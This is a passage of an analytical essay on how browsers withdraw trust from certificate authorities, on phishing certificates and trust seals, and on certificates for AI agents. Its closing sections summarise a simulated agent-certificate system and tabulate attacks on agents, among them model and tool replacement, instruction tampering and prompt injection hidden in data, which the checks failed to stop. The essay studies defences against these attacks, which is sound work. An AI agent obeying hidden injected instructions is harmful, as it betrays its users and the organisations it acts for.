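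The harm would also be harder to undo. The attacker in Iran mostly stole information, but a false agent could place orders and make agreements in someone else's name. The nearest precedent is DigiNotar's qualified certificates, of which there were about 4,200, according to Frantzen. The law gave signatures made with them so much weight that a person could hardly dispute one without proving fraud. Arbel and colleagues want something similar for companies run by AIs, whose official acts would have no legal effect without the company's certificate. DigiNotar's customers could replace their certificates within weeks, but if an intruder tampered with the issuer's logs, an AI-run company might be unable to show which of a year's contracts were its own.

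Expelling the issuer would stop its honest agents along with the false ones. If the honest agents ordered a hospital's supplies or ran a company's payroll, their users would ask for a delay, as the Dutch government did, and the forged credentials might keep working in the meantime. Important agents should probably hold credentials from two independent issuers, so that a shop can reject one issuer without stopping the agent. Each issuer should also be limited to vouching for a defined group of agents. DigiNotar could vouch for any website, so the break-in there endangered Gmail.

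Public logging would help here too, but it conflicts with privacy. A web certificate names a site whose owner wants visitors, whereas the agent ID that Chan and colleagues propose describes a single running copy of an agent. A public list of those IDs could reveal who uses which agent and for what. One compromise is to log the developers' certificates and keep the credentials of individual copies private. An intruder at a developer could then forge those credentials without leaving a public trace, so the shops that accept them would need another way to detect forgeries.

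## Symantec, Entrust and others: how browsers withdraw trust from certificate authorities

In 2017 browser makers had to decide whether to expel Symantec, a far larger authority than DigiNotar. As of early 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates. They removed it, but took 21 months from the first public complaint to do so. They have since made the procedure close to routine.

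### Who makes the rules

The shared rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, an association in which certificate authorities and browser makers vote on standards. It first met in May 2005 and adopted its Baseline Requirements in November 2011, a few months after the DigiNotar break-in, according to Sleevi's *What's Wrong With the Ecosystem*. The requirements specify how an authority must check that an applicant controls a domain, what a certificate must contain, and how fast the authority must revoke a faulty one (24 hours in the worst cases, five days in most others). A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the authorities and a majority of the browser makers that cast votes.

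The power to expel an authority belongs to the root programmes, the teams that run the root stores, and not to the forum. Each team can also add its own rules. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate to about a year. Apple then announced that its software would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days, and the authorities had to comply because websites need certificates that work on iPhones. The authorities resisted less in 2025, when the forum agreed to cut the limit in stages to 47 days by March 2029. The Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* describes this change as the result of years of advocacy by Google's team.

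Google launched Chrome's own root programme in 2022. Until then, Chrome had mostly used the operating system's list and added its own restrictions. The central requirement of the current policy, which the Chrome Root Program (2026) published in February, is that the value of an authority's root certificate to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it. Google measures value mainly by use, such as how many live certificates lead back to the root and how often Chrome relies on them. Google Chrome's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025), a presentation to the forum, applied this requirement to roots that issue only test certificates.

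The test favors large authorities. Any authority in the store can vouch for any website, so a small one can do about as much damage as a large one but offers much less value to offset that risk. A large authority can therefore make more mistakes before it fails the test. Readers complained about this in 2011 when they called Comodo too big to fail, and Google has more or less written this advantage into its policy.

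Google judges risk using audits and incident reports. An outside auditor must examine each authority every year, with no gaps between the periods covered. Whenever an authority breaks a rule, it must also publish a report in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, even if it thinks the breach was harmless. The report explains what went wrong and what the authority will change, and anyone can question it. An authority that misses a deadline for revoking certificates must file a second report about the delay. Under these rules, DigiNotar's silence would itself have been a breach. Google takes the public discussion into account but still acts "at its sole discretion".

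### Symantec, 2017 to 2018

Symantec sold certificates under several brands, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In 2015 its staff issued test certificates that the domain owners, including Google, had not asked for. Google responded by requiring Symantec to put all its new certificates in public logs from June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, a researcher who had been searching such logs, told Mozilla's mailing list about more certificates that looked wrong.

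Symantec at first identified 127 bad certificates. After further questioning, Google's engineers put the number by March at 30,000 or more, issued over several years. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduced their reasoning that Symantec had let at least four other organisations cause certificates to be issued from its systems, had supervised them poorly, and had been slow to disclose their failings when it learned of them. Symantec strongly objected to Google's action, as CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017) reported, and stood by the figure of 127. Part of the dispute was probably about what to count, since a certificate can be accurate even if nobody checked it properly. A browser cannot determine whether such a certificate is accurate.

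The audits had again been clean. Ernst & Young's Korean firm reported no problems for the year to June 2016 at CrossCert, a Korean company that was one of the four organisations. Symantec explained that CrossCert had issued all 127 certificates either before June 2012 or after June 2016, so those audits could not have caught them. But Symantec also reported a problem unrelated to the dates. In a document filed in Mozilla's bug tracker, it said that the auditors first blamed CrossCert for not disclosing all the authorities it issued from, then said that they had received the full list and had sampled fewer of them to save money. Symantec stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Korean firm.

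Google could not simply delete Symantec's roots. Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of the certificate checks in Firefox. That figure overstates the likely disruption because it gives extra weight to busy sites, many of which could easily replace their certificates. But some site owners needed Symantec's old roots to reach old devices that recognised few others. Google also worried that showing many warnings would teach people to ignore them, and that people would blame the browser if it was the only one showing them.

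Its first proposal, in March 2017, was to lower the maximum age of Symantec certificates release by release, from 33 months to nine. After four months of public argument Google settled on a different plan, most of which Mozilla shared:

- From 1 December 2017, another company would have to issue any new certificates sold under Symantec's brands.
- In April 2018, Chrome would reject certificates from before June 2016, when Symantec did not yet have to log everything.
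- In October 2018, Chrome would reject everything else from Symantec's old systems.

Customers got about nine months' notice for the oldest certificates and fifteen for the rest. Mozilla had wanted to reject the oldest in December 2017, but Google avoided dates around the new year, when many companies freeze changes to their systems. During the nine months' notice, browsers kept accepting certificates that Google considered unsafe.

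Symantec sold the business to DigiCert, a competitor, rather than rebuild it. The price was $950 million and a 30% stake, according to Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017). Customers mostly just needed a new certificate, and the business continued under an owner that the browser makers trusted. This was a much gentler end than DigiNotar's, and the threat may have worked because Symantec still had a business to sell as long as it cooperated.

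### Entrust, 2024

Entrust committed a smaller offence than Symantec but handled it worse. In March 2024, after a tip from Ryan Dickson of Google's Chrome team, Entrust found that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required web link to the document describing its practices. They were "extended validation" certificates, for which the authority also checks the legal identity of the company behind the site. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) reports that Entrust kept issuing certificates with the same fault and did not start revoking the faulty ones. Entrust argued that the missing link had no effect on security and that mass revocation would hurt its customers, and it proposed changing the rule.

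After an outcry Entrust agreed to revoke the certificates, but it did so slowly. The rules allowed five days, and by 1 May it had revoked 55% of the certificates. In a separate case it had revoked 310 of 1,176 certificates. Entrust had made similar mistakes in 2020, including late revocations, and had promised to do better.

It was debatable whether this justified expelling the company. Nobody had shown that an attacker could exploit the missing link. Mozilla considered the incidents relatively minor at first and said that Entrust's poor response had made them much worse. *Mozilla Entrust Issues*, a post in a newsletter about web certificates, accused Entrust of gross negligence but argued that its record was not yet as bad as those that had led to earlier removals, and that root programmes had milder options.

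The better argument for expulsion is that harmless faults offer the only safe way to see how an authority would behave in an emergency. If Entrust couldn't replace 26,668 certificates in five days when nothing was at stake, it probably couldn't have done so after a break-in like DigiNotar's. An authority that decides for itself which rules matter is also hard to supervise. But expulsion meant that customers who had done nothing wrong had to replace working certificates.

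Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced on 27 June that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November and accept older ones until they expired. It cited six years of compliance failures and broken commitments. Companies that used Entrust certificates on their internal networks could override the decision by installing Entrust's root on their own machines. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) followed a month later, with a cut-off of 30 November. Mozilla had asked Entrust for a plan to restore trust, and found Entrust's new promises not meaningfully different from those it had made in 2020 and broken.

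Entrust first arranged to keep its customers by checking applicants on behalf of another authority, SSL.com, which would issue the certificates and take responsibility for them. In January 2025 Sectigo (2025) announced that it had bought Entrust's public certificate business, and Entrust (2025) reported that the transfer was complete in September. Sectigo is the current name of Comodo's certificate business.

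### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025

On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telephone company, and Netlock, a Hungarian firm. The cut-off was 31 July, two months later. As in earlier cases, certificates issued before that date would keep working until they expired.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gave almost the same reasons for distrusting two companies as Google had given for Entrust: a pattern of compliance failures, unmet commitments and no measurable progress. It named no specific incident and did not say which company had done what. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a specialist's blog post, supported the decision and explained what such a pattern usually involves. The authority blames a bug or a missed review without asking why it happened, repeats the mistake,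 then fails to deliver the promised fix. Readers had to go through the incident reports of Netlock, one of the two companies, to find out whether this was true of it. Mozilla had published a numbered list of Entrust's failings, and Google should have done the same here, particularly because the two companies were unrelated.

In *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025), the Chrome Root Program warned both companies that they had to keep following its policy until their roots left the store, or Google might remove the roots sooner. This warning matters because an authority with no future in the business has less reason to follow the rules.

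Chunghwa Telecom also issued certificates for Taiwan's government. Earlier in 2025, one of the company's roots had been due to lose Mozilla's trust for websites only because it was more than 15 years old. In *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA*, Mozilla considered delaying the removal, until 1 August at the latest, while the government replaced about 12,000 certificates using both Chunghwa Telecom and a second Taiwanese authority. The Dutch government had needed more time in 2011 for much the same reason.

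Neither company's survival depended on Chrome. Chunghwa Telecom has its telephone business, Netlock also sells electronic signatures, and Google's decision affected only website certificates.

A 2026 case shows how routine removal has become. Google now wants each root in its store to serve only websites. On 10 July it told Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority, that the company's root also supported uses such as electronic signatures, and that Chrome would reject certificates issued from it after 30 September. Nobody had accused the company of issuing a false certificate. It had twice confirmed that it would follow the policy, but clopez (2026), writing on its behalf in *Firmaprofesional*, admitted that it had left several of Google's other messages unanswered. The company didn't contest the decision, and by the end of August it was selling website certificates issued by DigiCert.

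### Rejecting only new certificates

Browser makers call the method they used against Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock a distrust-after date. It relies on the signed timestamps that Certificate Transparency logs give each certificate. Suppose a certificate carries timestamps t₁ to tₖ from different logs, and the browser maker sets the cut-off at T. For the distrusted authority, Chrome accepts the certificate only if

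min(t₁, …, tₖ) ≤ T.

A certificate also includes a start date, but the authority sets that date and can falsify it. WoSign, a Chinese authority, backdated certificates in 2016 to get around a ban on an outdated hash function. An authority can't backdate a log's timestamp unless the log's operator helps.

After a browser stops accepting newly issued certificates from an authority, the older ones it still accepts all expire within about the longest lifetime the rules allow. The browser maker can then delete the authority's root without breaking any site. For Entrust, the limit was 398 days, so a site that renewed on the last day could keep its certificate until mid-December 2025. Under the 47-day limit due in 2029, the same process would have finished before the end of 2024.

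This eases the "too big to remove" problem because nothing breaks on the day of the decision. Site owners change supplier when their certificates come up for renewal, so the browser maker can drop a bad authority without cutting off that authority's customers. Symantec's removal was harsher because Google also doubted certificates Symantec had already issued and made sites replace them early.

The method's main limit is that it leaves old certificates in use until they expire. That is acceptable when an authority has been careless, but if an intruder has been forging certificates, the forgeries keep working too. A browser maker that knows when the break-in began can set the cut-off to that date, since the intruder can't obtain earlier timestamps. But every legitimate certificate issued since then would also fail at once, which for a large authority would break many websites. Even a slow removal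 might not work for the largest authorities. Let's Encrypt, a free authority, now serves hundreds of millions of websites, and it's untested and unclear whether its competitors could take them all on within one certificate lifetime.

The method also fails in software that can only trust a root completely or not at all. When Mozilla gave its root store a distrust-after date for Symantec's roots in 2020, the maintainers of Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, could not copy it, so they deleted eleven of the twelve roots. This broke several applications, including a Microsoft tool that used those roots to check software packages. After many complaints, Debian put the roots back.

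### How quickly different root stores act

*Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021), the source for that episode, compared the histories of ten root stores. Of the 200 most common kinds of browser and app in a sample of web traffic, it traced 77% to three root programmes: Mozilla's (34%), Apple's (23%) and Microsoft's (20%). Android, Linux and various programming tools copied Mozilla's list, often late.

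Researchers counted how many days before or after Mozilla each of the other organizations they studied dropped the authorities whose removal Mozilla considered urgent. These included CNNIC, a Chinese state body that had let a customer forge certificates; StartCom, which secretly belonged to WoSign; and Certinomis, a French authority that had helped StartCom's certificates keep working after browser makers rejected them.

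| Root store | DigiNotar | CNNIC | StartCom | Certinomis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 37 days before | 944 after | 53 before | still trusted after 607 |
| Apple | 6 after | 758 before | one root still trusted after 1,175 | 577 after |
| Debian and Ubuntu | 16 after | 256 after | 120 before | 332 after |
| Android | no figure | 131 after | 21 after | 430 after |
| Amazon Linux | no figure | 571 after | 461 after | 630 after |

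The figures are rough. Ma and colleagues often knew only the date a company published its next list, and they dated Mozilla's removal of DigiNotar more than a month after Mozilla shipped it. The table also leaves out partial measures. Mozilla stopped accepting new CNNIC certificates in 2015, two years before it deleted the roots, and Apple deleted CNNIC early but kept a list of 1,429 certificates it would still accept. Even so, gaps of a year or more are too large to be caused by the method. DigiNotar, where an attack was under way, was the only case in which all the stores with figures acted within weeks of each other.

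The main browser makers have moved closer together since then. DigiCert, writing for customers it hoped to win, listed their announced cut-off dates for Entrust as 11 November for Chrome, 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla. These dates don't show what happened on the many servers and devices that copy Mozilla's list. Delays there matter for AI agents, because an agent is more likely than a person to connect through a programming tool with an old root store.

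### Can Google judge its own competitors?

A few companies make these decisions, and one of them, Google, also sells into the market it polices. Google announced its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services, in January 2017, within days of the first complaint about Symantec. That March, a user in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* joked about a conspiracy theory and asked whether the two events were connected. Another user replied that Symantec's failure to follow the rules was the more likely explanation.

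The reply seems right. Ayer, an outsider, raised the problem, the evidence was public, and Mozilla reached nearly the same conclusion. Symantec's certificate business went to DigiCert and Entrust's went to Sectigo, not to Google. The agreement between browser makers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mozilla has long earned most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. But Mozilla argued with Google over dates and published its own findings, which suggests it wasn't simply approving Google's decisions.

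Favouritism towards an authority that a browser maker owns would be harder to spot than an attack on a rival. Microsoft also runs both a root store and an authority, and in 2025 Microsoft PKI Services had to explain in Bugzilla why it had missed the same five-day deadline that Entrust missed. Questioners cited what Microsoft had told Google's team about how automated its systems were, and asked why those systems hadn't met the deadline. These companies do face public questions, but it is unknown whether Google would ever expel its own authority or Microsoft's, and I doubt that outsiders could force it to.

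### Kazakhstan's interception certificate

Governments have tried to bypass browser makers as well as influence them. In 2015 Kazakhstan unsuccessfully asked Mozilla to accept a state root certificate. In July 2019 the country's internet providers told customers to install one themselves. Once it was installed, a provider's equipment could pose as a website, read the traffic and pass it on to the real site without triggering a browser warning. The interception targeted a few dozen domains, mostly social media and messaging services, and lasted about three weeks.

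That August, Apple, Google and Mozilla made their browsers reject the certificate even on devices whose owners had installed it. Kazakhstan tried again with a new certificate in December 2020, calling it a cybersecurity exercise, and Apple, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft blocked it within about two weeks.

The government argued that the certificate protected citizens from fraud, hacking and illegal content, and that national law allowed it. It could also have pointed out that browser makers allow many employers to inspect their staff's traffic in the same way, though the comparison is not very convincing, since an employer owns the computer and its staff can use another one at home. The browser makers answered that the certificate exposed people's passwords and private messages, and that installing it was hardly a free choice, because people who refused lost access to the sites. Even so, four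 American organisations overruled a government inside its own borders, with no procedure for hearing its side.

The browser makers could not stop Kazakhstan from blocking the sites outright or promoting its own browser, but they did stop it from secretly reading the traffic of people using the main browsers.

### Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation

European Union law limits how browser makers can withdraw trust from some certificates. The revised eIDAS regulation on electronic identity, in force since May 2024, covers "qualified" website certificates, which state the legal identity of a site's owner and whose issuers answer to national regulators. Article 45 requires browser makers to recognise these certificates and display the identity, and it bars mandatory requirements for them beyond the regulation's own. Under Article 45a, a browser maker may act against particular certificates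 if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. It must then notify the authorities. If the regulator investigates and leaves the certificate's status intact, it asks the browser maker to reverse its action.

Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the draft in 2023. They argued that an authority approved by any one member state could vouch for any website in the Union, and that browser makers would struggle to remove it. A government could then do what Kazakhstan had tried, with legal backing. The Entrust case suggests a less dramatic worry. Browsers withdrew trust from Entrust because of years of small failures and broken promises, and a regulator might well decide that none of these was a breach of security.

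Supporters replied that people should be able to see who runs a website, and that elected governments should not let a few American companies decide whom to trust. They have a point about accountability, because a regulator has to give reasons that a court can review. Google ended the website business of Netlock and Firmaprofesional in Chrome with two or three months' notice, though both are European firms that answer to European regulators.

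The final text softened the conflict. Its preamble leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure connections. ETSI, a European standards body, has specified a way for a site to use two certificates: an ordinary one, from an authority in the browser's root store, secures the connection, and a qualified one linked to it identifies the site's owner. If browsers handle qualified certificates only in this way, a rogue authority could make them display a false owner's name but could not intercept traffic by itself. The danger the researchers described would return if regulators or courts required browsers to accept a qualified certificate alone for securing a connection.

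Governments can also gain influence without passing a law. Ma and colleagues found 30 roots that only Microsoft trusted, including roots of the Brazilian, South Korean and Tunisian governments that had failed to get into Mozilla's store. The researchers mention anecdotal evidence that business relationships, especially with government authorities, explain some admissions.

### Why authorities believed the threat

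Symantec and later Entrust sold their certificate businesses, even though both disagreed with the browsers' decision. Neither could expect to wait it out, largely because the evidence was public. Anyone could look up the certificates in the logs and read the authority's explanations in Bugzilla, so Mozilla did not have to rely on Google's account. A browser maker that acts alone risks losing users to a browser that still opens the affected sites, but the shared evidence made it likely that the others would follow.

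Customers could also switch to another authority easily, since one authority's certificate works much like another's and visitors to the site see no difference. Where switching was harder, as with old devices or thousands of government sites, browser makers gave customers more time or considered doing so.

Browser makers also don't depend on fees from the authorities they police. Their business suffers if sites stop working or if attackers rob their users, so they have reason to avoid both withdrawing trust too readily and leaving it in place too long. The auditors who passed DigiNotar and CrossCert did depend on fees from the authorities they audited, and app stores and card networks are closer to the auditors' position.

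An agent registry could copy the public reports and the distrust-after dates fairly easily, but comparable evidence would be harder to gather. Software can check a certificate against the rules in a fraction of a second, which is how people established that 26,668 of them lacked a required link. No comparable test can show that an agent misled a seller or ignored its user's instructions, and the records that might prove it would often be private.

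## Phishing sites with valid certificates, and proposals for certificates for agents

Browser makers expel authorities that issue certificates carelessly, but criminals can also get certificates from careful authorities. A phishing site imitates a bank or a shop to collect people's passwords. Its owner controls a name like paypal-help.example, so the certificate is correct, and visitors' connections to the site are encrypted even though a criminal runs it. This raises the question of whether an authority could also certify something about the applicant's conduct.

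### Let's Encrypt's case against judging content

Let's Encrypt, which a nonprofit runs, had to decide before it opened whether to refuse certificates to phishing sites. Its head, Josh Aas, argued in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* (2015) that authorities are badly placed to check more than control of a domain. They see little of a site after issuing its certificate, whereas Google and Microsoft crawl the web constantly. A site's content can change much faster than an authority can issue or revoke certificates, and one page may be fraudulent while the rest of the site is honest. Browsers can also warn visitors when they recognise a phishing page, whereas refusing a certificate only removes the lock icon. And a phisher whom one authority turns away can try another, so the checks are only as effective as those of the least strict authority.

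Aas also worried about mistakes. Let's Encrypt wanted every site to use encryption, and once that happened, a site without a certificate could hardly operate. An authority that judged content would then decide who could publish, which he called "probably not a good role for CAs". Let's Encrypt still checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites until January 2019, because many people weren't ready for authorities to give up on fighting phishing.

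Critics thought that an authority as large as Let's Encrypt could at least refuse the obvious cases. In 2017 Vincent Lynch, who worked for a certificate seller, looked at Let's Encrypt certificates for names containing "PayPal". From a sample of 1,000, he estimated that 14,766, or about 97%, had gone to phishing sites. Slashdot's *Over 14K 'Let's Encrypt' SSL Certificates Issued To PayPal Phishing Sites* reports that phishers later used 461 such certificates from all other authorities combined, partly because they knew that those authorities would refuse the name. Refusing names seems to have worked for the authorities that did it, but the phishers went to Let's Encrypt instead, as one would expect from Aas's argument about the laxest authority.

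Kim, Cho and colleagues (2021) argued in *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem* that certificate authorities weren't following their own rules. The CA/Browser Forum required them to revoke misused certificates, keep a record of requests they had refused over suspected phishing, and look harder at high-risk requests. The researchers posed as a phisher, applied for certificates, and then reported the certificates to the authorities that had issued them. The authorities failed to check suspicious names, accepted keys that phishers had already used, and rarely revoked certificates. The researchers found the same pattern in certificates from real phishing attacks.

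Most of Aas's argument doesn't refute this criticism. A certificate authority can keep a record of keys it has already linked to phishing, and read reports people send it, without crawling the web. But a phisher can make a new key in a second, so the benefit might be small.

Phishing sites have adopted certificates about as widely as honest ones. Digital Transactions reported in 2020 that 77.6% of phishing sites used HTTPS, the encrypted web connection that requires a certificate, up from just over 10% about three years earlier. A later count by the security company Fortra put the share at 82% and found that it was levelling off. *PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) reports on 33,387 scans of phishing pages collected between April and August 2026. With free hosting services excluded, Let's Encrypt had issued the certificates in 68.0% of the phishing scans with certificate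 data, against 38.3% of the benign ones. A Let's Encrypt certificate is therefore a weak warning sign. If one site in 1,000 were a phishing site, the chance for a site with such a certificate would be a little under two in 1,000.

About 45% of the phishing scans were of pages on free hosting services. The host usually holds the certificate for these pages, so a certificate authority that vetted every applicant would still not vet the phisher. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (2026), a study of Danish websites, notes that no single feature reliably separates phishing sites from honest ones, because honest sites now share many of the features that used to identify phishing sites.

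### "Stripe, Inc" of Kentucky

Extended validation was the certificate industry's attempt to certify more than a site's name. The authority also checks which company is behind the site, and browsers used to show that company's name next to the address. The PKI Consortium (2019), an industry group, gave the example of Bank of America, whose certificate identified it as a Delaware corporation and listed its registration number and a confirmed place of business in Chicago. With these details, a customer or the police would know whom to pursue if something went wrong.

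In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The payment company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, and American states don't prevent people from reusing a name from another state. Comodo then sold Carroll an extended validation certificate for his company. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes his account that the process took less than an hour and cost about $177. The certificate was especially misleading in Apple's Safari, which hid the site's address completely and showed "Stripe, Inc" in its place (Willison, 2017), so a phisher wouldn't have needed a convincing domain.

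Comodo had made no mistake in checking the company, but it revoked the certificate in March 2018 on the grounds that Carroll had chosen the name for its potential to confuse. Comodo reversed the decision after he complained publicly. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* (2018) apologised and explained that his site had carried an essay about the problem and had made no known attempt to deceive anyone. Helme, in *The power to revoke lies with the CA*, suspected that Comodo had objected to looking bad. An employee with no instructions for such a case had been able to cancel a lawful company's certificate.

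DigiCert (2018) described a possible fix. It compared each request with the extended validation certificates it had already issued, and if another customer had the same name, it normally asked that customer to authorise the new certificate. This would have stopped Carroll, but it also gives the first customer certified under a name a say over certificates for every later company with that name.

Browser makers stopped displaying the company name mainly because people didn't use it. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which Google hid the name from 1% of Chrome users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group included millions of copies of the browser. Over two weeks in January 2019, the researchers measured whether hiding the name made people leave pages sooner, submit fewer forms, download fewer files or become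 less willing to let Chrome fill in their card details. Most of these measures didn't change. The main difference was that people who saw the company name clicked on it more often.

The experiment tested whether people notice a missing company name on a site that otherwise looks right. This was the right case to test, because a defence against phishing has to work on convincing copies. The experiment didn't test how people would react to a missing name beside an obviously wrong address. Google moved the company name into a menu in Chrome 77 later that year. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explained that the display didn't protect people as intended, took up space and could show confusing company names. Apple had already removed the name from Safari in 2018, and Firefox followed Chrome.

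Authorities still issue extended validation certificates, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) date from July. These certificates may be more useful to AI agents than they were to people, because software doesn't overlook a field and can compare a registration number as easily as a name. A shopping agent that already had the real Stripe's number would have rejected Carroll's certificate. But it would need a reliable source for that number, and a correct number still wouldn't show that the company was honest.

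### Seals of approval that attracted the wrong sites

Privacy seals were meant to certify conduct directly. A website paid an organisation such as TRUSTe, agreed to its rules on personal data, and displayed its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software visited websites, gave each sign-up form a different email address, and counted the messages that arrived. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and look for spyware. Edelman compared these results with the seal organisations' membership lists for about half a million popular sites.

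| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It also held among only those sites with downloads or sign-up forms, a check he made because these sites have more ways to fail a test.

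His explanation is adverse selection. This happens when one side of a market knows something that the other can't see, and those with the most to hide are the keenest to take part. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. A site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses gains much more, and if the certifier mostly relies on what applicants report about themselves, the site can get the seal as easily as anyone. In terms of probability, a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

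P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

In Edelman's data, 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17%) had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy sites (0.38%). A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site less if it displayed the seal.

TRUSTe had little reason to be stricter, since the sites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had reportedly revoked two seals in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman also found that its members had become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. The comparison is rough because he judged the earlier members by their later behaviour.

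TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site had to make changes before getting it. This shows that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that it caught the right sites. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor tested things TRUSTe had never promised. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a member could send, and one member's form produced 485 emails a week. Visitors probably didn't know that and took the seal as a sign of general good behaviour.

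The BBBOnLine seal, from an American business association, seems to have done better, although three bad sites are too few to be sure. Applicants had to join a local branch and undergo a detailed evaluation. The process was slow, and the programme had issued only 631 seals. It later closed to new applicants. Strict checking may have made the seal more reliable, but it also kept the programme small.

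### Signed malware

Certificate authorities do judge conduct in code signing. A software maker signs its programs with a certificate, Windows checks the signature, and the authority is supposed to revoke the certificate if someone uses it to sign malware. Attackers get these certificates by stealing keys from honest companies or by impersonating companies. In 2017, Doowon Kim, Tudor Dumitras and a colleague reported finding 189 malicious programs with valid signatures. In 2018, Kim, Dumitras and others estimated that authorities took more than five months on average to revoke a stolen certificate after malware signed with it had appeared.

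Even a prompt revocation may not be enough. Windows keeps accepting an old program after its certificate expires if a timestamp shows that the maker signed it before then. An authority that revokes a certificate must therefore choose the date from which signatures stop counting. If it picks a date after the attacker's first use of the key, some of the malware will still have valid signatures, but if the date is too early, honest programs will stop working. The same choice would arise if an attacker took over a shopping agent's key, because somebody would have to decide which of its past orders still counted.

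### What an agent's certificate could contain

An agent's certificate would need to hold more information than a website's, because an agent acts on somebody else's authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, warns that services often can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. It recommends that an agent prove both that it is an agent and what its user has allowed it to do.

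"The agent" can also mean several things. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate the trained model, the agent that someone builds from it by adding instructions and tools, the copy running at a given moment, and the permission it has from a person or company. A certificate has to specify which of these it describes. The fields that come up most often differ a good deal in how well anyone can verify them:

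| Field | How to verify it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The issuer checks company records | Whether the operator is honest |
| Key | The agent signs each request | Whether someone stole or shared the key |
| Permissions | The user or employer signs a list of them | Whether the agent keeps to what the user meant |
| Expiry | The recipient checks the date | What changes before that date |
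| Model, instructions and tools | The agent's computer sends a signed report | Whether that computer reports truthfully |
| Audit result | The recipient checks the auditor's signature | Whether the audit was any good and still applies |

Only the audit result is directly about conduct, and its signature just proves that the auditor issued it. If operators choose and pay their auditors, those with the least reliable agents will have the most reason to look for a lenient auditor, as happened with TRUSTe. An issuer could check for this by repeating Edelman's comparison with agents. If customers dispute purchases by certified agents as often as purchases by uncertified ones doing similar work, the audits aren't helping.

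### A simulated system of agent certificates

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built and tested a certificate system for agents that work across organisations. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority and can vouch only for its own agents, whereas DigiNotar had no such limit. The certificate is short and lists the organisation, the agent's role, the issuer, the dates and an identifier derived from the agent's key. Nguyen and Husain left out descriptions of the agent's abilities because none of their checks would have used them.

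When a request arrives, software outside the AI model checks the signature and certificate. It compares the agent's model, tools and a hash of its instructions with an approved version. It then checks every attempt to read from or write to a database against fixed rules, such as a ban on changing another organisation's records, and logs each action it allows.

The researchers simulated eight organisations, though the attacks involved only two. They ran 14 kinds of attack on agents built from five older or smaller models, usually with 75 trials of each. Adding the checks raised the share of attacks that failed from 43% to 84%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before, and the checks took less than a thousandth of a second per request. The average hides large differences:

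| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Changing its instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool with a harmful one | 79% | 100% |
| Repeating a completed transaction | 15% | 75% |
| Telling another organisation to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Hiding instructions in data that the agent reads | 51% | 52% |
| Combining private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

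The checks worked best where software could compare two values and refuse any difference. They did nothing against prompt injection, in which the agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions even though its certificate is valid, its model is approved and its own instructions are unaltered. Combining data from two offices looks exactly like some legitimate work, so the system could only flag it for human review.

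The perfect scores come from a simulation in which everything ran in one process on one computer, so the software could inspect the agent directly. Between real organisations, the recipient would depend on a report from the computer that runs the agent, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised computer could send a false one. Special hardware could make such reports harder to fake, but they haven't built that part. The scores are therefore good evidence that these checks catch unauthorised changes inside an honest organisation, but much weaker evidence that they would catch an operator that wants to deceive.

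### Nobody to issue the certificates

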